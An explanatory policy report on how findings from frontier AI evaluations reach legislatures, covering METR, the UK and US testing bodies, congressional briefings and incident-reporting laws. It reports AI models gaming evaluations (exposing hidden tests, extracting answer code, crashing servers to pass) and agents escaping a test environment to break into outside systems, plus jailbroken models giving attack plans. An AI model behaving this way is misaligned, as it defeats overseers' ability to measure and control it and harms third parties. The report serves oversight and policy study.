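# How findings from frontier AI evaluations reach legislatures, and the rules for sharing them

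## What capability evaluations find and who holds the results

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, such as the newest in OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude series. Developers cannot tell everything a model will be able to do from its design, so they and outside testers run capability evaluations. These are structured tests in which the tester gives the model a task, such as breaking into a simulated company network or helping with a step of biological work, and records how far it gets. A finding is the result and the conditions under which the tester obtained it.

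Much of the work of evaluating AI capabilities happens out of public view. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the paper that set up Britain's testing body, reported that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies that build them, where no government or outsider could verify the results. Two government institutes and several outside groups now also test frontier models. Legislatures that want to regulate these systems or oversee their government's response rely on whatever the testers share.

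### What a legislator might receive

"The results" of an evaluation can mean four different things. The transcripts are the raw record of the commands the model typed, the output it got back and, where the developer allows it, the model's written reasoning. A score condenses many transcripts into a number. The evaluator's judgement of risk is an opinion about what the score means for harm outside the test, and policy advice is a view of what someone should do in response. Each step adds assumptions, so two people can agree on the transcripts and disagree on the score, the risk and the policy.

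METR's June 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much can happen between recording a model's transcripts and scoring it. METR (2026) is a nonprofit research group whose best-known measure is the "50% time horizon". According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR gives a model over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, records how consistently it finishes each, and calculates the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Task length is the time a person needs, not the time the model runs.

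GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, by METR's definition, at a higher detected rate than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In some runs it packed code into its intermediate submissions that exposed a task's hidden tests. In another task it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR then had to decide what such a run was worth:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
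|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond the tasks' reliable range |

Every row covers the same model and the same runs, yet the highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. A committee that heard only "about 11 hours" would place GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6. If it heard only "over 270 hours", it would think the model could do nearly seven weeks of a person's work.

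METR concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, rather than on any of these numbers. Someone who read only the conclusion would not know that it relied partly on the developer's own figures. METR was also somewhat reassured by the misbehaviour itself. The model cheated overtly, and OpenAI had itself caught and reported incidents, so METR thought that worse tendencies would probably have shown up too. It said that it could become more worried if future models appeared to misbehave much less. Few legislators would see a falling rate of misconduct as a warning unless someone explained this reasoning.

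Cheating is also why somebody has to read the transcripts. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched past test logs from the US government's testing unit. On one internal benchmark, where the model is supposed to exploit a particular software flaw, it succeeded by simply crashing the server in at least 4.8% of the logs. On the two public benchmarks they list, they found cheating rates of a few tenths of a percent or less. An automatic grader had passed all of these runs.

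The AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK government's AI testing body, built a simulated corporate network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete the attack. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

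AISI had told the model to attack and had given it network access and a budget of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). The network had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model paid no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore judged only that the model can attack at least small, weakly defended systems once it has access, and that the test cannot settle whether it could attack well-defended ones. It advised organisations to apply security updates, control access and keep good logs. A legislator could use the same 3 in 10 result to argue for delaying releases or spending more on defence, but that argument would also need premises about attackers, costs and alternatives that the test does not supply.

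Ten attempts is also a small sample. If the attempts are independent, a standard binomial calculation shows that three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The result also applies to only one version of the model. A newer checkpoint (a later saved state of the same model) finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts when AISI tested it. Chance could explain part of that rise, but the newer version also finished a second simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. After that, a legislator could have quoted the April figure correctly and still given an out-of-date account of what the model could do.

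### Tests with the safeguards switched off

Developers add safeguards to their models, such as training to refuse dangerous requests and filters that block them. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a US announcement of May 2026, mentions that developers frequently give government testers models with safeguards reduced or removed. AISI has had developers' cyber filters switched off to bring out a model's full capabilities, and it notes that the public does not get the model in this form.

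Testing a model without its safeguards estimates what an attacker could do after defeating them or stealing the model. The estimate may be too low, since testers may fail to draw out everything the model can do. Finding out what an ordinary customer can obtain, or how hard the safeguards are to break, requires testing the model with the safeguards on. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues for publishing both sets of results, because together they inform policy in a way that neither does alone. A minister who cites only the test with safeguards will understate what a determined attacker could do with the model, while a critic who cites only the test without them will give the impression that anyone with an account has the capability.

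For open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the difference shrinks. In its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, NIST (2026) pointed out that users who host such a model themselves can bypass its safeguards, no matter how well those safeguards resist prompts designed to defeat them.

### Who holds the findings

Developers hold more evaluation results than anyone else. They test first, keep the transcripts and decide which outsiders get access to a model and in what form. Their managers choose what to publish, usually in a system card, the document in which a developer reports its own tests at release. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, for example, OpenAI reported its own alignment tests and concluded that the model was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. Investors and customers pay for this work, and no outsider needs to approve what developers choose to publish.

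Independent evaluators run themselves but depend on developers for access. They include METR and the security firm Irregular, whose *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported on attacks against current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. METR has been unusually open about its terms. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says that both sides understood this review as a check for confidential material, and that METR changed no conclusions because of it. It also says that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that rested on non-public information, and that the public should therefore not rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. METR's earlier report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max carried the same notice of OpenAI's review.

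The US government's AI testing unit began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and left its job much the same, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. By October 2026 it had become CAISSI, whose full name appears in the title of NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISI)*; "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. The unit tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, so officials hold findings about systems that the public has never used.

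CAISI had no statute of its own in mid-2026. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported in June that a US House committee had approved a bill to give it one. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that neither federal officials nor AI companies are legally required to listen to CAISI. A finding held within the executive branch evidently does not always shape its decisions. Transformer found that CAISI was only peripherally involved when the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, although it seems to have tested the model in question days earlier.

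Commerce Secretary Lutnick and, increasingly, the White House control CAISI. In April 2026 the White House removed a new director, Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned about three months later, and the director of NIST took over as acting head, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that Lutnick had invited two White House officials to co-manage CAISI and that three of its senior staff would move to the White House. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), that the White House link was so far an informal reporting line. Critics quoted in the story fear that politics will bias or mute the findings, while others expect CAISI to gain prominence and perhaps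 money. According to Transformer, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June, though one on GLM-5.2 still came out in July.

Britain's AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government launched in 2023 with £100 million. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November and was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which puts it under a minister. Ministers created it through a policy paper, not an Act of Parliament. According to that paper, the institute is not a regulator and has no responsibility for decisions to release a model. The institute, too, needs companies' agreement for access. It promised to "appropriately share its findings" with policymakers, regulators, companies, foreign partners and the public. The word "appropriately" leaves much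 to the discretion of the institute and the ministers above it, who could in principle withhold a result much as their American counterparts can.

In practice, AISI has more money and better political connections than CAISI. Transformer says AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and over three times its staff, while the Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's. The funding comparisons differ largely because Transformer counts about $15 million for CAISI this year, including half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, while the Associated Press counts only the regular $10 million. AISI's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. This role gives AISI's findings a short route to the head of government, but not to Parliament.

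### What a legislature does with information

Legislatures make law, set budgets, question the executive, and investigate, and they need a different part of a finding for each task. To write a threshold into law, members need scores and the conditions behind them, because a different scoring rule can change the number they regulate. To investigate whether officials ignored a warning, they need the transcripts, or at least the evaluator's dated judgement. To set a budget, they mostly need to know what the testers could do with more money, though procedural rules can still stop them from providing it. In June 2026, members of the House Science Committee wanted to authorise more for CAISI, but a House rule limited their bill to a $20 million ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee.

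A legislature's power over the executive depends on the constitution. American voters elect Congress and the president separately. Congress can refuse money, subpoena witnesses and documents, and pass laws the president opposes, although it needs two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. It can remove the president only through impeachment. The majority party in each house mainly controls these powers, so a finding that reaches only the minority may lead to little more than letters and speeches.

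A British government, by contrast, holds office because a majority in the House of Commons supports it. Ministers sit in Parliament and answer questions there, and committees can take evidence from them and from officials, including AISI's. The Commons can bring the government down, but most of the members whose votes would be needed are the government's own supporters. A troubling finding therefore tends to affect policy through pressure from the governing party's backbenches, committee reports and amendments in the House of Lords. A government that fears losing a vote may change its policy beforehand, without a defeat appearing in the parliamentary record.

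There are three gaps between a test and any of these uses. One is between the developer and the executive branch. American companies share test results with CAISSI by agreement, and Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that a new presidential task force will examine whether AI laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards.

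Once executive branch officials have the results, they know more than the legislature does. NIST's announcement of the May 2026 agreements describes evaluators from across government taking part in the tests and giving feedback through a task force of agency experts, but it does not mention Congress. Members of Congress may not know that an evaluation exists, which makes it hard for them to ask for it.

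Legislators may learn things they cannot repeat to the public. A closed-door briefing on AI can inform a committee but leave voters unable to judge what the committee does next. The Associated Press observes that car safety has much less of this problem, because a US agency crashes the cars itself and shares the data with everyone. A published system card reaches the executive, the legislature and the public at once, but it contains only what the developer chose to include. A law requiring developers to report privately to a government department would narrow the information gap between developers and the executive, but widen the one between the executive and the legislature.

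## Briefings and demonstrations by AI companies

When a company volunteers to brief legislators, it chooses what to show, whom to invite and when to hold the briefing. A statute that requires a report sets at least some of these terms. The House Homeland Security Committee, which oversees the Department of Homeland Security and its cyber defence agency, CISA, held at least four closed sessions on AI models between 22 April and 13 May 2026. AI companies ran three of them, and one of the department's research centres ran the other.

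### The April sessions

In late April, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the committee's staff separate classified briefings, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. They discussed their newest models, the consequences for the security of critical infrastructure, and a White House memo that accused China of copying American models on an industrial scale. Anthropic was withholding Claude Mythos Preview from the public because the model could quickly find and exploit serious software flaws, and OpenAI had decided to release GPT-5.4-Cyber in tiers.

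A committee aide called the briefings "proactive engagement". The chairman, Andrew Garbarino, a New York Republican, said such meetings help make sure that "Congress is asking the right questions". Neither mentioned a test result or a request for one. OpenAI described the session as one of several it gave House and Senate committees that week, and Anthropic said it regularly briefs congressional staff, who draft members' questions and bills. The following week, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had been discussing AI with Garbarino, introduced a bill for a federal AI framework.

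The Department of Homeland Security's National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), not an AI company, ran the 22 April demonstration of jailbroken models with the House Homeland Security Committee and opened it to every member of the House. According to the committee's *ICYMI—Politico* (2026), which reprints Politico's story, members could interact with American and foreign models that no longer refused dangerous requests. NCITE calls such a model "abliterated", meaning someone has disabled its refusal mechanism, and calls a model that still refuses "censored". Its researchers had asked one of each for a plan to attack the celebrations of America's 250th anniversary in Washington and hurt as many people as possible. The censored model refused and the abliterated one gave step-by-step instructions. Garbarino asked a model how to kidnap a member of Congress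 and got an answer in under three seconds.

After the demonstration, August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, told reporters that "guardrails need to be attached" and that Congress and the executive branch should work with industry. Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican who chairs the committee's cyber subcommittee, found it extraordinary that most of the tools were available off the shelf, and said that Congress was "light years behind". The presenters concealed the models' names, so members could not raise what they had seen with the developer or ask an independent tester to repeat it.

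### The Mythos demonstration in May

On 13 May Anthropic demonstrated Mythos to the committee's members, again behind closed doors. CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic's Mythos* relays a report that Anthropic's Josh Tilstra and Logan Graham led the session. Tilstra is on the national security policy team. Graham is on the frontier red team, which tests Anthropic's models for dangerous capabilities, so members could question someone close to that testing. Several who might have pressed him hardest were absent, including Ogles, his Democratic counterpart Delia Ramirez, and the committee's senior Democrat, Bennie Thompson.

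A committee aide told reporters that the model identified software vulnerabilities and reasoned through them, according to Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026). Members described the demonstration more vividly. Lou Correa, a California Democrat, said in an interview with Nickel and Miller (*New era of cyber threats*, 2026) that Anthropic's staff had used Mythos to show "how to break into my bank account". Garbarino gave the fullest account at a public event in June, which the House Homeland Security Committee's *We Need to Be Able to Defend At Computer Speed* (2026) transcribes in part. He recalled that the presenters told the model to find a vulnerability in a bank and empty accounts, and that it did so and also found and fixed the flaw.

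James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, said the briefing "made clear that we have entered a new era of cyber threats", and wanted advanced AI defences to reach state and local governments and infrastructure owners. Garbarino wanted CISA to have Mythos so the agency could check government networks for flaws. A second attendee told CyberScoop that members of both parties focused on preserving America's lead in AI, which they thought depended mostly on computing power. Members also asked whether Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was affecting other agencies. The Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it resisted some uses of its models.

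Committee Democrats then asked Anthropic for a classified briefing, and Ogles planned a hearing. Senior members of the House and Senate armed services committees and the Senate homeland security committee told Nickel and Miller that they also wanted to see the model's hacking abilities. Anthropic was due to brief more lawmakers that week. The press reported no requests for a success rate or for the records of failed runs.

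Ogles's subcommittee held its hearing on AI and cybersecurity in June. The witnesses came from Google, the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body), a security company and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group. Graham had testified before the subcommittee in December 2025, months before Anthropic announced Mythos, but nobody from Anthropic testified in June. Members therefore could not use that hearing to question the company publicly about its Mythos claims.

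### What a live demonstration can establish

If a model empties bank accounts in front of a committee, even one success is strong evidence that it can do so, at least under the conditions in the room. Legislators who would never read a technical report will also remember the demonstration.

A single success is weak evidence of how often a model succeeds. If a presenter makes one attempt and it works, the true success rate could lie anywhere between 2.5% and 100%, by the same kind of binomial calculation as for AISI's ten attempts. Even that range assumes that the presenter did not pick the task because it works, and presenters naturally rehearse. If a model can solve only 5% of the tasks of some kind, a presenter who tries 50 of them in advance has a 92% chance of finding at least one that it solves, and can bring that one to Congress without cheating.

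AISI's April evaluation of the same model offers a direct comparison:

| | Anthropic's May session, as attendees described it | AISI's April evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Find a flaw in a bank, empty accounts, then fix the flaw | A 32-step attack on a corporate network |
| Success rate | Not reported | 3 complete attacks in 10 attempts |
| Failed or partial runs | None described | 7 incomplete attempts; 22 steps completed on average over all 10 |
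| Comparison | None described | Next best model averaged 16 steps; a human would need about 20 hours |
| Conditions | Target's defences and human help not described | Told to attack, given access and 100 million tokens; no active defenders |
| What an absent member can consult | Colleagues' recollections | A published report |

Anthropic may have given members figures during the session, but colleagues who missed it, and anyone who later had to be persuaded, heard the story of the bank without them.

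The missing comparison with older tools matters most for policy. If an ordinary vulnerability scanner would have found the same flaw, the bank needs better maintenance, and keeping Mythos from the public does not protect it. The case for controlling the model is much stronger if only Mythos could find the flaw. Correa's and Garbarino's accounts fit either possibility.

A demonstration is better evidence when the audience sets the task. At the NCITE session, presenters could not have rehearsed every question a member might type. But Garbarino's kidnapping question showed him only that the model would answer, and quickly. Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, said the models also answered when asked how to make a nuclear bomb. Few legislators could tell a workable design from a fluent but useless one. NCITE did compare a model that refuses with one that does not, but only on a single request,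 about the anniversary attack.

Evaluation reports can also depend on AI companies, as METR's did on OpenAI's approval. But readers who dislike METR's scoring rule can recalculate the results with one of the alternatives it published, while people who watch a demonstration have no results to recalculate.

Members later estimated how far China was behind Mythos, which they could not have learned from watching a demonstration of the American model. In May Garbarino worried that China might be only six to twelve months behind. In July members of his committee and of the House's China committee took part in a closed-door war game, playing US officials responding to simulated cyberattacks. The House Homeland Security Committee's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026) quotes Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican who led the members' participation, as saying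 that the committee had "been briefed extensively" on Mythos and its destructive potential, and that China was three to five months behind. The gap may have narrowed between May and July, or the two men may have had different sources. The war game explored what might follow if China obtained capabilities like those of Mythos, so it could test members' decisions but not the estimate of when that would happen.

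### The seller as witness

The aide who described the Mythos session said it had reinforced the urgency of letting federal agencies "responsibly access and deploy the most advanced U.S. models" to patch flaws before adversaries exploit them. A demonstration that makes the model look more dangerous in an adversary's hands also makes government adoption seem more urgent. The same argument would help Anthropic sell its models, since agencies that adopt them may become paying customers. The company was also in a legal dispute over the Pentagon's label, so a committee that wanted more agencies to use Mythos was a useful ally.

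The aide may still be right. A model that finds flaws for attackers can also find them for defenders, and AISI's results support the view that Mythos is unusually good at this. But AISI recommended only routine security measures, which an agency can take without buying Mythos. After a session with NCITE, which was not selling a model, members talked about guardrails. That session dealt mainly with terrorism, so the choice of presenter cannot explain the whole difference in members' reactions, but its possible influence is a reason to hear more than one presenter before drawing a lesson.

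Anthropic can reasonably reply that almost nobody else could have shown members Mythos in May. The company had restricted the model to a small group of researchers, agencies and companies, and CISA reportedly did not have full access. A committee that refused demonstrations from developers would have had to judge Mythos without seeing it.

This justifies accepting the demonstration, but not relying on Anthropic alone. The National Security Agency (NSA) had access to Mythos, according to people who spoke to Nextgov/FCW. The agency's head, General Joshua Rudd, briefed the two leading members of the Senate Intelligence Committee on the model, so at least two senators heard about it from someone other than Anthropic. AISI's evaluation was already public. The House committee could have asked the NSA or AISI to comment on what Anthropic showed. It could also have asked Anthropic who had chosen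 the target, how often the demonstration had failed in rehearsal, and whether an earlier model could do the same.

In June, Garbarino welcomed an executive order on AI and was pleased that it included CISA. A month earlier, he had called for the agency to get Mythos, but he did not link the order to the demonstration in his remarks.

### What companies promise to share

Many developers publish safety frameworks describing how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks, but these do not necessarily commit them to telling legislators about worrying results. Under a typical clause in the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the company aims to share information with "appropriate government authorities" if a model reaches a danger threshold and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Google DeepMind decides whether the risk is material, which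 authorities are appropriate and what to send them. The clause does not name a legislature, so the company could honour it by writing to a government department without telling Congress or Parliament.

Such latitude is common in these documents. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about significant actions, including pausing development. The scores measure risk management in general, so a low score does not prove that a company withholds information from legislators. But when a promise to share information is worded this vaguely, an outsider can hardly ever show that the company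 has broken it.

Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had weakened from one version to the next without clear justification. A company that promised to inform a legislature could drop that promise in its next revision, unless a law prohibited this.

### When members ask for the records

Voluntary briefings came under more strain in summer 2026, because legislators now wanted to hear about failures. In July, OpenAI models escaped a testing environment during an internal evaluation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations.

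On 3 August, Ogles and Ramirez, who had missed the Mythos demonstration, jointly asked OpenAI for a briefing. According to the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026), they wanted to know how the models had circumvented safeguards and why nobody had identified the activity sooner. A week later, 19 House members urged Speaker Mike Johnson to schedule open hearings with the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic. In a separate letter, 23 members complained to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company had "yet to release the relevant logs".

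A demonstration leaves out records like these logs. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Urge Johnson to Hold Hearings With AI CEOs* reported that neither chief executive had publicly responded to the letters, and that Johnson's spokesman had not responded to requests for comment. A letter from individual members does not oblige a company to hand anything over. A subpoena would, but Democrats could not count on the Republican majority to issue one.

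By September, members of both parties were making the complaint. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* describes a letter in which ten representatives told House leaders that Congress could not rely on companies' "self-selected public reporting of incidents of concern". Even a company that wants to be candid can brief legislators only on what it has noticed, and the representatives pointed out that OpenAI had been unaware for roughly a week that its model had hacked Hugging Face.

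### Outside experts and the House caucus

Members can also invite people who don't sell AI models, and can then hear disagreement that a company's own presentation rarely includes. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) describes an April roundtable where a House Oversight subcommittee met with academics, think-tank experts and AI executives. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction". One think-tank founder answered that he did not think AI would kill us, but that the government should seriously fund safety research. A former Pentagon official warned instead that America could lose its competitive edge.

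Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who had introduced a bill to pause AI development, invited senators of both parties to the year's best-known expert briefing, a private one-hour session on 16 September. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, named the speakers as Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI; Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute; and Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent researchers who had investigated the Hugging Face incident. Nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak, according to Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*.

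The three speakers offered different kinds of knowledge. Cotra had studied what OpenAI's agents did, and other investigators with the same records could check her account. Hinton gave a forecast, saying that Congress had "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to act, according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). His scientific standing gives members a reason to take the forecast seriously, but it doesn't rest on a test result they could examine. The panel was also not neutral, since Hinton and Tegmark had publicly argued for more caution for years and their host wanted a pause. No developer was there to respond, so members again heard mainly one side, though a different one from the side Anthropic had presented in May.

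This was a briefing rather than a formal hearing, so there was no transcript or sworn testimony, as HuffPost Greece's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026) notes. The public knows only what participants told reporters. Sanders had invited both parties, but almost everyone who came was a Democrat. *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실"* (2026), a report by the South Korean broadcaster SBS News that draws on NBC's reporting, names John Kennedy of Louisiana as the only Republican present. Kennedy said that even a 1% chance of AI becoming an independent, superior species deserved serious attention, and that Congress was not ready to attempt a global solution. Sanders announced a bill to place strict limits on AI development. Kennedy separately sought unanimous consent to quickly pass a bill to stop AI agents from escaping human control, but Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, objected, which blocked it.

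The House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which three representatives launched on 19 November, could make such briefings more regular and more balanced. According to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus* (2026), the caucus will promote safety legislation, raise public awareness, help shape Congress's AI agenda, and keep members' offices informed and in touch with outside experts. It will also bring developers, technical experts and government officials together to brief members and staff after significant incidents or developments. An official or independent researcher could then challenge a company's account during the briefing.

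Whitesides, a California Democrat, leads the caucus with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat. Seven of the 26 other founding members are Republicans. In *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, Smalley (2026) considers this notable given the White House's opposition to regulating AI. The caucus gives members outside the responsible committees a way to take part. But it is informal and has no subpoena power, so developers can choose whether to attend. The founders' announcement does not specify who decides that an incident is significant, how soon a briefing should follow, or which test records a developer should bring.

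## Reporting to legislatures under laws and bills

A developer can decline a congressional caucus's invitation to explain an incident, but a statute can require an explanation. Most laws and bills on frontier AI, however, have the developer report to an executive agency, which later writes a document for the legislature.

When a developer must report to an agency, officials see the original and decide what to do with it. Legislators are entitled to any report owed to the legislature, even if officials would rather they didn't have it. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, and the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the US House, each require both kinds of report, and their clauses determine what a legislator would receive. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the statute, and the U.S. House of Representatives'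 *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the bill as its sponsors introduced it.

The table compares them with New York's RAISE Act, the European Union's AI Act and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US Senate bill. It is current as of early December 2026.

| Law or bill | Who reports to whom | What, and by when | Confidentiality | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Developers to the Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days | Exempt from public-records requests | Up to $1 million per violation, large developers only | In force |
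| SB 53 | Large developers to the same office | Summaries of risk assessments of internal use, normally every three months | Need-to-know access; exempt from public-records requests | Up to $1 million per violation | In force |
| SB 53 | The office to the Legislature and governor | Anonymised, aggregated information on incidents, every year | Omits trade secrets and security-sensitive details | None | In force; reports begin 1 January 2027 |
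| RAISE Act (New York) | Large developers to a state AI office | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | Developers may redact what they publish | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act (US) | Developers to an under secretary of commerce | Critical safety incidents, within 72 hours | Need-to-know access | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Pending |
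| FRONTIER Act | The under secretary to Congress and the president | Anonymised, aggregated information on incidents, every year from 1 January 2028 | Omits trade secrets and security-sensitive details | None | Pending |
| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary to four committees | Emergency orders and the reasons for them, within 3 days | Classified annex allowed | None | Pending |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (US) | Developers to the Department of Energy | Information and access for testing, before deployment | Testing may be classified | At least $1 million per day | Pending |
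| AI Act (EU) | Providers to the European Commission | Serious incidents, without undue delay; test results on request | Commission must protect confidential information | Up to 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force |
| AI Act | The Commission to the European Parliament and Council | Reviews of the law, at intervals of up to four years | Not specified | None | In force |

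None of the bills in the table has lapsed yet. When the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, every bill it has not passed will lapse, and supporters must introduce it again.

### California's agency in the middle

Under SB 53, a large developer that releases a new frontier model must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can put these summaries in a system card. California's legislators can read them when the public does. The developer may redact them to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit. It must also keep the unredacted version for five years, but it doesn't have to send it to anyone.

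The law sets very different rules for findings about models that a company uses only internally. These findings may be the most important, since a developer often runs its strongest model in-house before customers get it. Large developers send a summary of any assessment of these models to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies. The office may give access only to staff with a specific need to know.

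SB 53 provides two routes for information to go from the office to the Legislature, and neither includes internal-use summaries. The attorney general or the office "may transmit" incident reports and reports from employees to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies. The annual report covers only incidents. So a developer could discover that an unreleased model had a dangerous capability and tell the office as the law requires, and no provision of SB 53 would bring the discovery to a legislator. A committee could try to subpoena the summary, but it would first have to suspect that the summary contained something worth seeing.

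Officials can withhold even incident reports from the Legislature, because they "may" forward them but are not required to. Before forwarding one, they must "strongly consider" any risk to trade secrets, public safety, national security or the developer's cybersecurity. They do not have to consider the harm of leaving the Legislature uninformed, or tell it that they are withholding a report.

The office must report to the Legislature every year, but it can summarise incidents and report them late. If a developer discovers an incident on 2 January 2027, just after the first report goes out, the office must have the developer's account by 17 January, while the Legislature may have to wait for the next annual report in January 2028. That report must be anonymised and aggregated. Aggregation is less useful here than for car accidents, where thousands of cases show a pattern, because few companies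 train models of this size. In a year with two incidents, a legislator would want to know whether the same developer had both and whether it had fixed the cause of the first before the second occurred. The report could not name the developer, and the office might have to leave out the cause too.

The legal definition of an incident determines which events must be reported. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) points out that the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not trigger mandatory reporting, because SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" so narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts, but the risk must threaten more than 50 people with death or serious injury, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model's deception of its developer counts even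 without injury, provided that it happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. California's annual report could therefore lawfully omit the most closely studied AI incident of the year.

SB 53 also lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law or guidance document with equivalent or stricter incident-reporting standards. Developers can then comply with the federal standards instead, which need not require any report to California. The annual report to the Legislature covers only incidents the state office has reviewed, so if developers chose the federal option, the report could become nearly empty even if incidents were increasing.

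Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty. The penalty applies to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, although smaller frontier developers must also report incidents. An agency that sends the Legislature a late or uninformative report faces no penalty, so members would have to pressure it through hearings and the state budget.

### New York and Illinois

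Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. Large developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident after determining that one has occurred, about a fifth of the time California allows. They will report to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. The office will also publish annual reports. A specialised office could build more expertise than a disaster agency can, but it is still part of the executive branch, and the 72-hour deadline applies to developers' reports to the office, not to the office's reports to legislators.

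Illinois has its own frontier-safety statute, SB 315. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the federal FRONTIER Act, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, groups SB 315 with SB 53 and the RAISE Act as closely related state laws that the bill's preemption clause is meant to displace.

### What Congress would get from the FRONTIER Act

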